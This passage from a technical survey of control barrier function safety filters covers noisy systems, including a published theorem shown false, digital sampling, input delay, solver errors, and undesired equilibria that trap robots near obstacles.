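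The filter doesn't need a detailed model of the full machine, but the tracking bound must still hold for that machine. For the cart, a filter based on the velocity-controlled model with γ = 2 would allow 4 m/s at a distance of 2 m. Following the safe velocity from there requires braking at 8 m/s², four times the cart's maximum.

### Random noise and the 2021 theorem

A bound δ on the error may not exist. Engineers often model sensor noise and turbulence as Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable can take arbitrarily large values. In continuous time, the usual model is

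dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)dt + σ(x)dW,

where σ(x) sets the strength of the noise and W is Brownian motion. Over a period of length t, each component of W changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance t, independently of the past. The mean rate of change of h is then

m = L_f h + L_g h u + ½tr(σᵀ∇²h σ).

The last term accounts for the curvature of h, since random steps in both directions change the average value of a curved function.

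*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; published in Automatica, 2021) extended the barrier condition to noisy systems. Its third theorem states that if the input keeps m ≥ −h wherever h > 0, a state that starts in C stays in C for all time with probability 1. This would have given noisy systems nearly the same guarantee as noiseless ones while requiring almost nothing extra.

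The theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the state is driven only by noise, with dx = dW and h = x. The mean rate m is zero, which is at least −h whenever h > 0, so the condition holds. The theorem would therefore imply that Brownian motion never becomes negative, which is false.

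The size of the failure is easy to calculate. Suppose the state starts at x = 1. After a path first reaches zero, it is equally likely to be above or below zero at any fixed later time. The probability that it has reached zero by time 1 is therefore twice the probability that it is below zero at time 1:

2P(W(1) ≤ −1) ≈ 0.32.

By time 10 the probability is 75%, by time 100 it is 92%, and it tends to 1 as time goes on.

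A condition on the mean rate is too weak to keep the state in C because noise dominates over short periods. In 0.01 time units, a mean rate of 1 moves the state by 0.01, while unit noise typically moves it by about 0.1. A state at the boundary stays in C without noise if ḣ ≥ 0 there, but noise can push it across before a moderate mean rate has any noticeable effect.

### The flaw in the proof and the corrected condition

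Clark's proof compares h with a simpler random process that is meant to stay below it. It divides time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level θ and shows by induction that the comparison holds on each successive interval between crossings. This covers all time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any period afterwards, however short. In their example, So and colleagues prove that all the crossing times after the start coincide. The induction therefore never gets past that moment, even after infinitely many steps.

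In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022), Nishimura and Hoshino had already noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result and given an example in which the state leaves C. So and colleagues, who include the theorem's original author, cite five later papers that used the guarantee.

They also prove a corrected version. It uses the function 1/h, which grows without limit at the boundary, and shows that it stays finite with probability 1. In terms of h, the condition is

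m ≥ s²/h − h²α₃(h),

where s is the strength of the noise in h and α₃ is a strictly increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. If the state starts in the interior of C, it then stays in C with probability 1. For unit noise and h = x, the required mean rate is about 10 at x = 0.1 and about 100 at x = 0.01.

An unlimited input is not enough by itself to guarantee safety. The analysis by So and colleagues considers a mean rate of κs²/h^p, with κ > 0. If p < 1 and the noise does not fade out, the state reaches the boundary with positive probability, even though the push becomes infinitely strong there for values such as p = ½. If p > 1, or if p = 1 and κ ≥ ½, the state never reaches the boundary. The corrected condition corresponds to κ = 1 near the boundary, which is about twice the push needed. Real actuators have limits, so no controller that uses them can guarantee safety with probability 1 if the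 noise does not vanish at the boundary.

### Probability bounds

For limited inputs, Nishimura and Hoshino require m ≥ ½bs² in the strip along the boundary where h ≤ μ. They say that a system starting further inside C than this strip stays in C forever with probability at least 1 − e^(−bμ). In their first example, with an input limit of 1 and noise of strength 0.1, this lower bound is 0.862.

The proof does not support the word "forever", because it covers the state only until it first leaves the strip on either side. In the simulated example, the nominal controller keeps driving the state toward the boundary, so the state repeatedly returns to the strip and risks leaving C each time. It eventually leaves C with probability 1, after an average of roughly 40 time units according to the standard formula for hitting times. The ten simulated paths could not reveal this. The bound 1 − e^(−bh(0))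 does hold for all time if the condition holds throughout C, as when a machine always moves away from a wall on average.

A finite time horizon avoids the problem. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, work in discrete time and note that unbounded noise eventually takes the state out of C with probability 1. At each step, they require an input for which h at the next step is at least a fixed fraction of its current value with probability at least 1 − q. The probability of staying in C for N steps is then at least

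(1 − q)^N.

With q = 0.1 and N = 20, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for all 20 steps is only 12%. To guarantee 99%, q must be about 0.0005 for 20 steps and below 3 in 10 million for an hour at ten steps per second.

Checking the condition for one step requires knowing something about the noise. If only the mean and variance of the change are known, the mean must exceed the required value by √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations, which is 3 for q = 0.1 and about 45 for q = 0.0005. If the noise is known to be Gaussian, 3.3 standard deviations are enough for q = 0.0005.

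Mestres and colleagues compared several such conditions on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with sideways Gaussian noise at every step. The table gives the smallest standard deviation, in metres, at which they found each condition infeasible for q = 0.1.

| Information about the noise | Noise level at which the condition fails |
|---|---|
| Mean, and an upper limit on the change | 0.03 |
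| Mean and variance | 0.16 |
| 3,252 samples, averaged | 0.13 |
| 113 samples, all of which must satisfy the condition | 0.21 |

The sample-based methods add a second uncertainty, because the samples may be unrepresentative. Over 20 steps, their guarantee of 12% holds with 80% confidence. In 400 simulated runs per method, the robot left the corridor far less often than the bounds allow.

A real robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp consistently left the safe set under both the nominal controller and a filter that ignored the disturbance. The filter based on averaged samples succeeded in four of five runs, but five runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports a closer match between the bound and simulated results for a simple linear system with an obstacle. The bound on the probability of staying safe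 for 50 steps was 96%, and 494 of 500 simulated runs were safe.

*Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) shows that when the state is also uncertain, the risk has two parts. The estimated value of h may fall below a chosen threshold, or it may stay above the threshold while the true h is negative. A higher threshold makes the first event more likely and the second less likely, so the designer picks the threshold that minimises the total risk. The bound on this risk gets weaker as the horizon grows.

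## Does the guarantee survive on a digital controller?

The theorem requires an input that satisfies the barrier condition at every instant. A digital controller measures the state every T seconds, solves the quadratic program once and holds the resulting input constant until the next update, which is called a zero-order hold. The state keeps changing during the hold, so even with an exact model and perfect measurements, an input that satisfied the condition at one update may violate it before the next.

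Take the robot on a line again, with ẋ = u, h = x and a wall at x = 0. Suppose the nominal controller always wants to approach faster than the filter permits. The filter then applies the fastest permitted approach, u = −γx_k, where x_k is the position at the k-th update. Holding this velocity for T seconds gives

x_(k+1) = x_k − γTx_k = (1 − γT)x_k.

With γ = 15 per second and T = 0.1 s, the factor is −0.5, so a robot that starts at 1 m would be at −0.5 m by the next update.

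| Time since the update | Position | Velocity applied | Lowest permitted velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 m | −15 m/s | −15 m/s |
| 0.02 s | 0.7 m | −15 m/s | −10.5 m/s |
| 0.067 s | 0 m | −15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | −0.5 m | −15 m/s | 7.5 m/s |

The robot hits the wall at full speed, but a log of the filter's constraint at each update would contain no violation. If the wall were a painted line, the robot would reach −0.5 m, where the filter would command 7.5 m/s back toward the line. That command would again satisfy the constraint exactly, and the robot would move to 0.25 m and then to −0.125 m.

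Keeping γT at or below 1 fixes the problem here. The factor 1 − γT is then nonnegative, and the robot moves in a straight line between updates, so it never crosses zero. But the barrier condition still fails during each hold, because the permitted speed falls as the robot advances while the applied speed stays the same. The continuous-time theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, and safety has to be proved separately.

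### Safety at the updates and safety between them

Discrete-time barrier conditions compare h at successive updates. A typical condition is h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − β)h(x_k), with β between 0 and 1, which keeps h nonnegative at every update. The condition does not limit h between updates, where *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) warns of brief violations.

These violations can be serious. In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, a satellite has to stay at least 1,000 m from a piece of debris. The two pass each other so fast that, if the satellite takes no action, it is too close for only 0.14 seconds. A controller that checked the distance once per second would probably miss the whole encounter.

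### A filter that fails at a thousand updates per second

Fast sampling doesn't always prevent violations. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, simulated a filter with T = 0.001 s that still let the state leave C. They used a linear model identified from data on a real quadrotor,

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −0.09x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 18.09u,

and an elliptical safe set with h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂². The nominal input was constant at −0.1, α(h) was h, and the state started at (0.5, −0.1), where h is 0.63. In continuous time, the theorem's proof would keep h above 0.63e^(−t) forever. In the 15-second simulation, the filter instead began to chatter, switching rapidly between inputs as far apart as −3.20 and 2.04, and the state left the ellipse.

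The cause is that L_g h is about −145x₂, so it is zero on the line x₂ = 0. L_f h is also zero there, so the filter passes the nominal input through unchanged, as it does with the cart at standstill. In continuous time the filter could correct this input immediately, but the computer applies it for a whole sampling period. Close to the line, the correction is also very sensitive to x₂ because its formula divides by L_g h, and it reverses direction when x₂ changes sign.

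The nominal input drives the state toward the left tip of the ellipse, at x₁ = −0.874 and x₂ = 0. In a linear approximation near the tip, the continuous-time filter would correct a small error in x₂ with a time constant of about 3.5d seconds, where d is the distance from the tip. Holding the input constant over each sampling period T makes such errors grow once T exceeds twice this time constant, so a 1 ms period is too long once d falls below about 0.00014. Since d shrinks roughly as e^(−t), sampling ten times as fast would delay this growth by only about 2.3 seconds.

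Brunke and colleagues propose three repairs, each of which prevented both chattering and violations in simulation:

- A penalty term, r‖u − k_safe(x)‖²/(2‖L_g h‖²), pulls the input toward a backup controller k_safe near the line. With r = 1, it is negligible at x₂ = −0.1 and has the same weight as the original objective at x₂ = ±0.007. It adds almost no computation but needs a safe backup controller. If this controller never moves the state away from the line, the system keeps using it indefinitely.
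- Rotating the ellipse by 30° moves the line where L_g h = 0 to states where the nominal input does no harm. The designer must know which states those are and check that the rotated function is still a valid barrier.
- A polygon can replace the ellipse, with a separate linear barrier for each side, chosen so that L_g h is never zero. This gives up part of the original safe set.

They also flew a 33-gram Crazyflie quadrotor, restricted to vertical motion, with a sampling time of 0.167 s. It started from a hover at about 1.25 m and sank because the nominal controller reduced the thrust by 5% of the quadrotor's weight. The ellipse covered heights from about 0.25 to 2 m.

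| Filter | Change in thrust while chattering, as a share of weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −14% to 37% | Left the ellipse |
| Penalty term | −0.16% to 2% | Stayed in the ellipse |
| Rotated ellipse | No chattering | Stayed in the rotated ellipse |
| Polygon | No chattering | Briefly left the polygon but stayed in the ellipse |

The flight results are consistent with the explanation but do not isolate the cause, because slow sampling and model error could also take the quadrotor out of the ellipse. Brunke and colleagues suggest these two causes for the brief exit from the polygon. The simulation is stronger evidence because it has no model error.

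### A margin for the hold

One remedy is to require more of ḣ at each update, enough to cover whatever can happen before the next one. Suppose the second derivative of h never falls below −η during the hold. Then, t seconds after an update,

h(t) ≥ h_k + ḣ_k t − ½ηt².

If the filter enforces ḣ_k ≥ −γh_k + ½ηT with γT ≤ 1, substitution gives

h(t) ≥ (1 − γt)h_k + ½ηt(T − t),

which is nonnegative throughout the hold. This is the condition of Garg and colleagues, rewritten for safe sets with h ≥ 0. For the robot on the line, h changes at a constant rate during each hold, so η is zero and only the requirement γT ≤ 1 remains.

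The drawback is a strip along the boundary in which h is not allowed to decrease at an update. When γ = 1/T, the strip is ½ηT² wide in units of h. An older method uses Lipschitz constants to bound how far ḣ can drift, which gives a margin that grows exponentially with T. Garg and colleagues calculated both widths for a simulated vehicle driving around an obstacle.

| T | Width with the older margin | Width with the newer margin |
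|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 420 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 s | 0.010 | 0.0000013 |

With the newer margin and T = 0.1 s, the vehicle could pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide. Computing η for the states reachable from the current one took 0.018 seconds per update. A single value for the whole safe set took less than a minute to compute in advance, but it may be larger than necessary at most states. In both cases, the bound's validity depends on the model's accuracy.

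### Predicting the next update

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, avoid derivatives of h altogether. Their filter predicts the state at the next update and requires, in the linear case,

h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − β)h(x_k) + δ.

If the gradient of h has length at most G and the state moves at a rate of at most M, h can change by at most GMT during a hold of length T. The margin δ is therefore chosen to be at least GMT. If the state starts in C, h is at least δ at the end of the hold, so it cannot have been negative at any time during the hold. This lower bound on δ shrinks in proportion to T.

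For a robot on a line with a top speed of 1 m/s and T = 0.1 s, δ must be 0.1 m, although the robot needs no margin if it moves in a straight line between two updates and is clear of the wall at both. One of the paper's simulations uses a smaller margin than the theorem requires. An acceleration-controlled robot starts at 2 m/s with T = 0.1 s, so δ must be at least 0.2, but the simulation uses 0.01. The robot stayed safe, but this does not follow from the theorem.

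The prediction covers a whole period, so the input appears in the condition for any relative degree. That alone does not make h a valid barrier. With h = p, the cart 3 m from the wall and rolling toward it at 4 m/s passes the check for T = 0.1 s, because it will still be about 2.6 m away at the next update. But it cannot stop before reaching the wall, so at some later update no admissible input will satisfy the condition.

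The exact condition is usually nonlinear in u. Tan and colleagues suggest linearising the dynamics, integrating them numerically or simulating many candidate inputs in parallel, listed here from least to most computation. A rigorous guarantee also requires adding a bound on the prediction error to δ. With fourth-order Runge–Kutta integration, this bound is proportional to T⁵. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) instead extends the high-order construction to held inputs.

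### Keeping the original safe set

Engineers often assume that fast sampling causes only small violations. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) prove this under regularity assumptions in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*. They treat the hold as a measurement error, since the controller acts on the state at the last update instead of the current one. If the state moves at a rate of at most B, this error is at most BT, where T is the sampling period. With α(h) = γh, the earlier δ/γ bound then limits the violation to an amount proportional to T.

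To prevent any breach, they add (1/ε)(L_g h)ᵀ to the controller's output, which pushes the state toward larger h. The original set is then invariant if

T < μ/(B(εL + M)),

where L and M are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and of L_g h, and μ is a positive lower bound on ‖L_g h‖ near the boundary.

For the robot with γ = 15 and T = 0.1 s, setting ε = 0.2 adds a velocity of 5 m/s away from the wall. The update becomes x_(k+1) = −0.5x_k + 0.5, which keeps the robot safe if it starts within 1 m of the wall, but it now comes to rest 0.33 m from the wall instead of approaching it. The theorem's bound is also conservative, certifying only sampling periods below 0.033 s when B = 10 m/s.

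The assumption about L_g h excludes the elliptical set that caused the quadrotor simulation to fail, because L_g h is zero at the tips of the ellipse. Bahati and colleagues also concede that the constants are difficult to find in practice. They therefore offer an event-triggered version, which updates the input when the barrier condition is about to fail. They prove a minimum time between updates, so the controller never has to make infinitely many updates in a finite time. This version does not need numerical values for the constants, but it requires continuous monitoring of the barrier condition.

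### Input delay

A delay between computing an input and applying it causes a similar problem even if the controller updates continuously. If the robot receives its command τ seconds late, its motion follows ẋ(t) = −γx(t − τ). A classical result on delay equations is that every nonzero solution crosses zero if γτ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. With γ = 15 per second, a 30 ms delay is long enough to cause this.

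*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) handles a known delay by predicting the state the machine will be in when a new input takes effect. The computer stores the inputs it has issued but the machine has not yet received, integrates the model forward from the current state through these inputs, and imposes the barrier condition at the predicted state. The method assumes an accurate model and a delay that is a whole number of sampling periods. The machine must also stay safe until the first new input arrives, because no filter can change what happens before then.

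Sampling and estimation errors require a further margin, so the robust filter enforces the barrier condition on a set of possible states around the predicted one. In a simulation, a Segway had to stay within 0.5 m of the centre of its starting area. The standard filter kept it there at 40 updates per second, but failed at 20 or with a 30 ms delay. The robust filter kept the Segway within the limit.

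*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car travelling at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another car moving at 14 m/s, with an actuation delay of 1.2 s. Without prediction to compensate for the delay, the car violated both its distance limit and its acceleration limit. With exact prediction, it satisfied both, and its acceleration matched the delay-free case, 1.2 s later. If the estimate of the delay is wrong, the prediction will be wrong too.

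When the predictor assumed a delay of only 0.6 s, the car violated the distance limit again. Kiss and colleagues restored safety by adding the linear and quadratic margins that Nanayakkara and colleagues use for measurement errors, and concentrating them near the boundary. Their theorem requires a bound on the effect of the prediction error. The extra margins can leave no input that satisfies both the distance and acceleration constraints, so the designer must also check that one exists.

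### Solver errors and missed deadlines

The filter also relies on a numerical solver, which may return a slightly wrong answer or none at all. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) tested solvers on 1,920 random optimization problems that each had a solution. A standard interior-point solver failed to report success on seven of them, all close to the limit of what the actuators could deliver, where the filter is most needed.

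Their own method handles one barrier with separate limits on each actuator. It first checks whether a solution exists by adding up the most that each actuator can contribute to ḣ. It then finds the solution in a number of steps bounded in advance. The method solved all 1,920 programs, and with 32 inputs its median time was 0.054 ms, compared with 0.524 ms for the interior-point solver.

The largest violation of the barrier inequality among its solutions was 5.63 × 10⁻¹². By the δ/γ bound with γ = 1 per second, a persistent error of this size would allow a breach of the same size in units of h. Rounding can still change the sign of a computed constraint value near zero, so a nonnegative computed value does not prove that the inequality holds. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore propose interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds on the true value. If these bounds prove neither that the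 input is acceptable nor that the program is infeasible, the case remains unresolved.

Even when a digital controller solves every optimization program correctly, the system can leave the safe set between updates, while the control input is held constant. Autenrieb and colleagues simulated an aircraft with a filter that updated every 0.01 s and had to keep the angle of attack below 0.24 radians. All 2,200 programs had solutions, and the angle stayed within the limit at every recorded update, whereas it reached 0.412 radians without the filter. They state that this does not establish continuous-time invariance, which would also require the angle to stay within the limit between updates.

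A correct command can still be unsafe if it arrives late. With γ = 8 per second and T = 0.1 s, the robot on the line moves safely from 1 m to 0.2 m in one period. If the next command arrives one period late and the old one stays in force, the robot would reach −0.6 m, outside the safe set. Median solving times cannot rule out such a delay, and Autenrieb and colleagues note that their measurements do not guarantee a worst-case time on real hardware.

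For very short deadlines, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact program with a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact program.

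## Does a system that stays safe also finish its task?

If every hypothesis of the theorem holds, including an exact model and a continuously updated controller, the robot stays in C. It may still never reach its goal, because standing still can satisfy the barrier condition forever, as it does for the parked cart. Progress toward the goal, a liveness property, has to come from the nominal controller, and the filter can prevent it.

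### The smallest correction at each instant

A safety filter minimises the change to the nominal input at the current state. It does not compare whole trajectories, so it cannot make a larger correction now to avoid a much larger one later.

For example, a velocity-controlled robot in the plane starts at (0, 6) and has to reach the origin, with positions in metres. A disc of radius 1.5 m, centred at (0, 3), lies in between. The nominal controller is k(x) = −(λx₁, x₂), where λ > 0 sets how strongly it corrects sideways errors. The robot starts on the vertical axis, where the sideways error is zero, so it drives straight at the disc. The filter slows it down, and it settles at the top of the disc, (0, 4.5).

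The shortest path around the disc is 6.77 m long, 13% longer than the straight line to the goal. The filter never steers the robot along this path, because any sideways velocity would move the input further from the nominal one. But while the robot stands at the top of the disc, the filter has to keep cancelling a nominal velocity of 4.5 m/s. The total correction therefore grows without limit, whereas driving around the disc would need only a finite amount.

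### When the obstacle becomes a trap

The disc comes from Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. With h(x) = ½‖x − (0, 3)‖² − ½(1.5)², the gradient of h at (0, 4.5) is (0, 1.5), and the nominal input there is (0, −4.5). This input would give ḣ = −6.75, but the barrier condition requires ḣ ≥ 0 on the boundary. The filter therefore adds

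(6.75/2.25)(0, 1.5) = (0, 4.5),

and the robot's velocity is exactly zero. The point is an undesired equilibrium, a state other than the goal at which the filtered system comes to rest.

Whether nearby states also end up there depends on how the robot moves along the edge of the disc. The nominal input is −∇V for V(x) = ½(λx₁² + x₂²), so without a filter the robot moves in the direction in which V decreases fastest. On the edge, the filter removes the part of this velocity that points into the disc, so the robot slides along the edge in whichever direction V decreases.

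The level curve of V through (0, 4.5) has curvature λ/4.5 there, and the disc has curvature 1/1.5. If λ > 3, the curve bends more sharply than the disc. The disc's edge on both sides of the top then lies outside the curve, where V is higher, so the robot slides back to the top. If λ < 3, V is lower on both sides and the robot slides away.

The same threshold follows from the equation of motion. Let θ be the robot's angle from the vertical, seen from the centre of the disc. On the edge,

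θ̇ = sin θ [2 − (λ − 1)cos θ],

which is approximately (3 − λ)θ near the top. The filter also lets the robot approach the edge from outside. For λ > 3, then, the top attracts from every direction. For λ < 3 it is a saddle, which attracts along one line and repels along the edge.

For λ > 3 the bracket is also zero where cos θ = 2/(λ − 1). This gives two more resting points, one on each side, both saddles. Any trajectory that starts at a smaller angle than these points ends at the top. This holds for every α, because the filter pushes only toward or away from the centre, which does not change θ.

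| λ | Small sideways deviation at the top | Resting points on the disc | Starts certain to end at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles every 0.35 s | One saddle | Exactly above the disc's centre |
| 2.9 | Doubles every 6.9 s | One saddle | Exactly above the disc's centre |
| 4 | Halves every 0.69 s | One trap, two saddles | Within 48° of the vertical |
| 6 | Halves every 0.23 s | One trap, two saddles | Within 66° of the vertical |

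A little noise is enough to move the robot off a saddle, though this may take a while. A robot that starts 0.001 radians from the top of the disc takes about 4 seconds to reach the side with λ = 1, and about a minute with λ = 2.9. With λ = 6, a disturbance would have to push the robot 1.74 m along the edge to free it.

### Programs that combine safety and stability

Reis and colleagues obtained this trap with a different controller, the quadratic program that combines a barrier with a control Lyapunov function. For V as above, it minimises ‖u‖² + pw² subject to the barrier condition and

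V̇ ≤ −V + w.

The variable w relaxes the progress requirement, and the constant p > 0 sets the penalty for relaxing it. At (0, 4.5), the barrier constraint rules out moving down, moving up would increase V, and moving sideways does not change V to first order. The optimal solution is therefore to stand still, with w = V = 10.125. Increasing p does not change this, because no permitted input would lower V. In a simulation with λ = 6, even a robot that started well to the side of the disc, at (4, 4), ended at the top.

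Reis and colleagues also give a general test for stability, but as printed it does not cover their example. The test requires the matrix H_V − cH_h to be positive definite, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h, and c is defined by ∇V = c∇h. At (0, 4.5), c is 3 and the matrix is diagonal with entries λ − 3 and −2, so the test fails for every λ. Their proof needs the condition only for directions along the boundary, where it reduces to λ > 3.

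The combined program can also stop a robot far from any obstacle. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) gives an example with dynamics ẋ = x + u, where the drift pushes the robot away from its goal at the origin. With V = ½‖x‖², the robot stops wherever ‖x‖ = √(2/p), which for p = 10 is a circle of radius 0.45 around the goal. Inside the circle, the penalty on control effort keeps the push too weak to overcome the drift, so the robot moves outward. A larger p shrinks the circle but never removes it. The example also contradicts a statement by Reis and Aguiar that the program makes the goal locally stable whenever the program has a solution.

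Tan and Dimarogonas repair this by starting from a nominal controller that already makes V decrease and using the program only to compute a correction. Assuming a regularity condition that makes the controller Lipschitz, they prove that C stays invariant, that the goal is locally stable and that the interior of C contains no other resting points. Resting points can remain on the boundary, and in their simulation with a disc-shaped obstacle, the robot could still get stuck behind the disc. They also warn that limit cycles, closed orbits that the state repeats forever, may remain.

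### Filters around a controller that reaches the goal

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied the plain filter. They assume unlimited inputs, a barrier condition that can hold with strict inequality throughout C, and a nominal controller that would bring every state to the goal if there were no filter. Let F(x) = f(x) + g(x)k(x) be the velocity under this nominal controller. A state x other than the goal is then an equilibrium of the filtered system exactly when h(x) = 0 and

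F(x) = δ g(x)g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some δ < 0.

The filter can push the robot along g gᵀ∇h, so the robot stops at boundary points where the nominal velocity points in exactly the opposite direction. This happens at the top of the disc, where δ = −3. At the bottom, (0, 1.5), the two vectors are also parallel, but δ = 1, so the nominal controller is already driving the robot away from the disc and the filter does nothing.

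Neither the choice of h for a given C nor the choice of α affects where these points are, because on the boundary α(h) is zero for every α and every valid h for the same set has a gradient in the same direction. α also doesn't affect whether a point attracts nearby states. Tuning α changes how quickly the robot approaches such a point, and sometimes which starting states lead to it, but doesn't remove the point. This limits what one can expect from a learned method, described in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025), that adjusts α during operation to shorten deadlocks.

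Mestres and colleagues also count the equilibria for a single bounded obstacle in the plane. If each equilibrium is either a saddle or a trap, there is one more saddle than there are traps. The disc has one saddle for λ < 3, and two saddles and one trap for λ > 3.

Every continuous controller fails to reach the goal from some starting points. If robots started in a closed ring around the disc and all reached the goal, with motion that depended continuously on where they started, the ring would end up as a small loop near the goal without crossing the disc. This is impossible for the same reason that a rubber band around a post cannot come off while staying flat on the table. At best, a continuous controller fails only from a thin set of starting points, as with the disc for λ < 3.

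### Running away and going in circles

A filtered system can also fail its task while it keeps moving. For example, suppose a cart with position p, velocity v and unlimited acceleration has to come to rest at p = 0, and its safe set is v ≥ p − 1. The goal is inside this set, and h = v − p + 1 is a valid barrier. But if the cart starts at p = 2 with v = 1, no safe controller can bring it to the goal, because staying safe requires ṗ ≥ p − 1, which makes p − 1 grow at least as fast as eᵗ. After five seconds the cart is at least 149 m from the goal.

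Mestres and colleagues conclude that every underactuated linear system, meaning one with fewer inputs than state variables, has a safe set for which any controller produces unbounded trajectories. Their half-space construction supports this only if the input can steer the state anywhere, at least indirectly. In the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ and ẋ₂ = u, the input cannot affect x₁, yet the controller u = −x₂ takes every state straight to the goal, so the state never leaves a half-plane that contains both the start and the goal. If the safe set C has a bounded boundary, as it does around a finite obstacle, a linear α with a steep enough slope keeps trajectories bounded for any given bounded set of starting states.

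A steep linear α also rules out limit cycles in the plane, but not in three dimensions. In a counterexample by Mestres and colleagues, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The drift alone would bring every state to the origin. It shrinks x₁ at a rate of 1 per second and the other two coordinates at a rate of 6, while turning the state around the x₁ axis at 1 radian per second. With the filter, one trajectory circles the x₁ axis forever, once every 6.3 seconds, on the side of the ball farther from the origin, at x₁ = 2.4 and 0.92 from the axis. This happens for every α and every valid h.

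This example is the disc with λ = 6, reduced by a third and rotated around the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre. The two saddles become a ring, and the turning motion carries the state around it. Like the saddles, the ring repels nearby states along the surface. States on one side slide toward the goal, and states on the other side end at the trap at (3, 0, 0). The trap is the greater danger in practice, because the slightest noise would end the circling.

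Some safe sets make the task impossible for any controller. In another example from the same paper, a vehicle on a line has its goal at 0, but the constraint forbids it from moving right while it is between −2 and −1. Every position in that interval is an undesired equilibrium for every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. Redesigning the filter would not help, because the vehicle can only reach the goal from there by moving right.

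### Repairs for a single robot

The simplest guarantee uses the nominal controller's Lyapunov function as the barrier. Mestres and colleagues show that, with h = c − V, the filter never intervenes in C and every trajectory that starts in C reaches the goal. But for the disc with λ = 1, the largest such set that avoids the obstacle extends only 1.5 m from the goal. It contains none of the starts from which the robot would have to drive around the disc.

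Another approach is to change the Lyapunov function V. Reis and Aguiar call a Lyapunov function and a barrier compatible if the combined program has no stable equilibrium except the goal. In the disc example, λ = 1 is compatible but λ = 6 is not. They derive conditions for compatibility for quadratic functions and two classes of systems: linear systems, and systems without drift that can move in every direction. They also propose a controller that reshapes V during operation to meet these conditions. Compatibility rules out only stable equilibria away from the goal, so some starting points may still lead to a saddle.

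Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) instead rotate V around the goal while the robot moves. A resting point can exist near the obstacle only if ∇V and ∇h are parallel there, so they add a barrier that keeps the two from becoming parallel. In their simulations, every robot reached the goal, including from the starts that had previously led to the trap. They state a theorem that no boundary equilibria remain for a convex obstacle, but Tan and Dimarogonas point out that it assumes, without proving, that the larger program has a solution. A robot that starts close to the disc on the vertical axis also violates the additional barrier from the start, so invariance does not apply to it. The argument about the ring of robots still holds, because rotating V continuously does not let the ring pass through the disc.

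Perturbing the filter can free a stuck robot, but Reis and Aguiar warn that one such method changes the safety constraint. They say this could let the state leave C if the deadlock is on the boundary. Under the assumptions of Mestres and colleagues, all the filter's deadlocks are on the boundary. Perturbing the nominal input before it enters the filter avoids this risk, because the filter still enforces the barrier condition. But with λ = 6, the perturbation would have to last long enough to carry the robot past one of the saddles.

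Dead ends are harder to escape. Suppose the obstacle is a V-shaped wall that opens upward, with its lowest point at (0, 3) and sides rising at 45°. For every λ > 0, a robot inside it slides down either side to the lowest point, where the barriers of the two sides together cancel the nominal velocity and the robot stops. The 2025 analysis by Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar covers such equilibria at the intersection of several boundaries. To escape, the robot has to drive away from its goal for a while, but making the smallest correction at each instant does not produce that motion.

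Xue and Figueroa (2026), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, address this case by adding a constraint that guides the robot along the obstacle's surface. One version of their method reduces the number of undesired equilibria for star-shaped obstacles, which contain a point from which straight lines reach every part of the surface without leaving the obstacle. The other version works for obstacles of any shape and eliminates the undesired equilibria caused by a conflict between the nominal input and the barrier. Both versions are also meant to reduce what they call "dysfunctional circulation," in which a robot keeps moving near an obstacle without getting away from it.

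They prove convergence to the goal with a hybrid Lyapunov function, which combines continuous motion with discrete changes. Discrete decisions, such as whether to pass on the left or the right, get around the limit on continuous controllers. The guarantee applies to robots that can be treated as points once the obstacles are enlarged. It also requires accurate local knowledge of the obstacles' boundaries and a nominal controller that reaches the goal when there are no obstacles. They exclude stops caused by actuator limits that leave the program without a solution. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots, including among moving people.

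### Deadlock between robots

Two robots that meet head-on can stop each other in the same way. If each drives straight toward a goal behind the other, and a barrier keeps their centres at least R apart, the filter stops them at that distance. When both robots are velocity-controlled with equal gains in all directions, and a joint filter corrects them, the vector from one robot to the other changes exactly as the single robot's position does near a disc with λ = 1. The deadlock is then a saddle, and a small sideways error resolves it in open space. In a doorway or narrow corridor, the robots have no room to pass, so one has to wait or back up.

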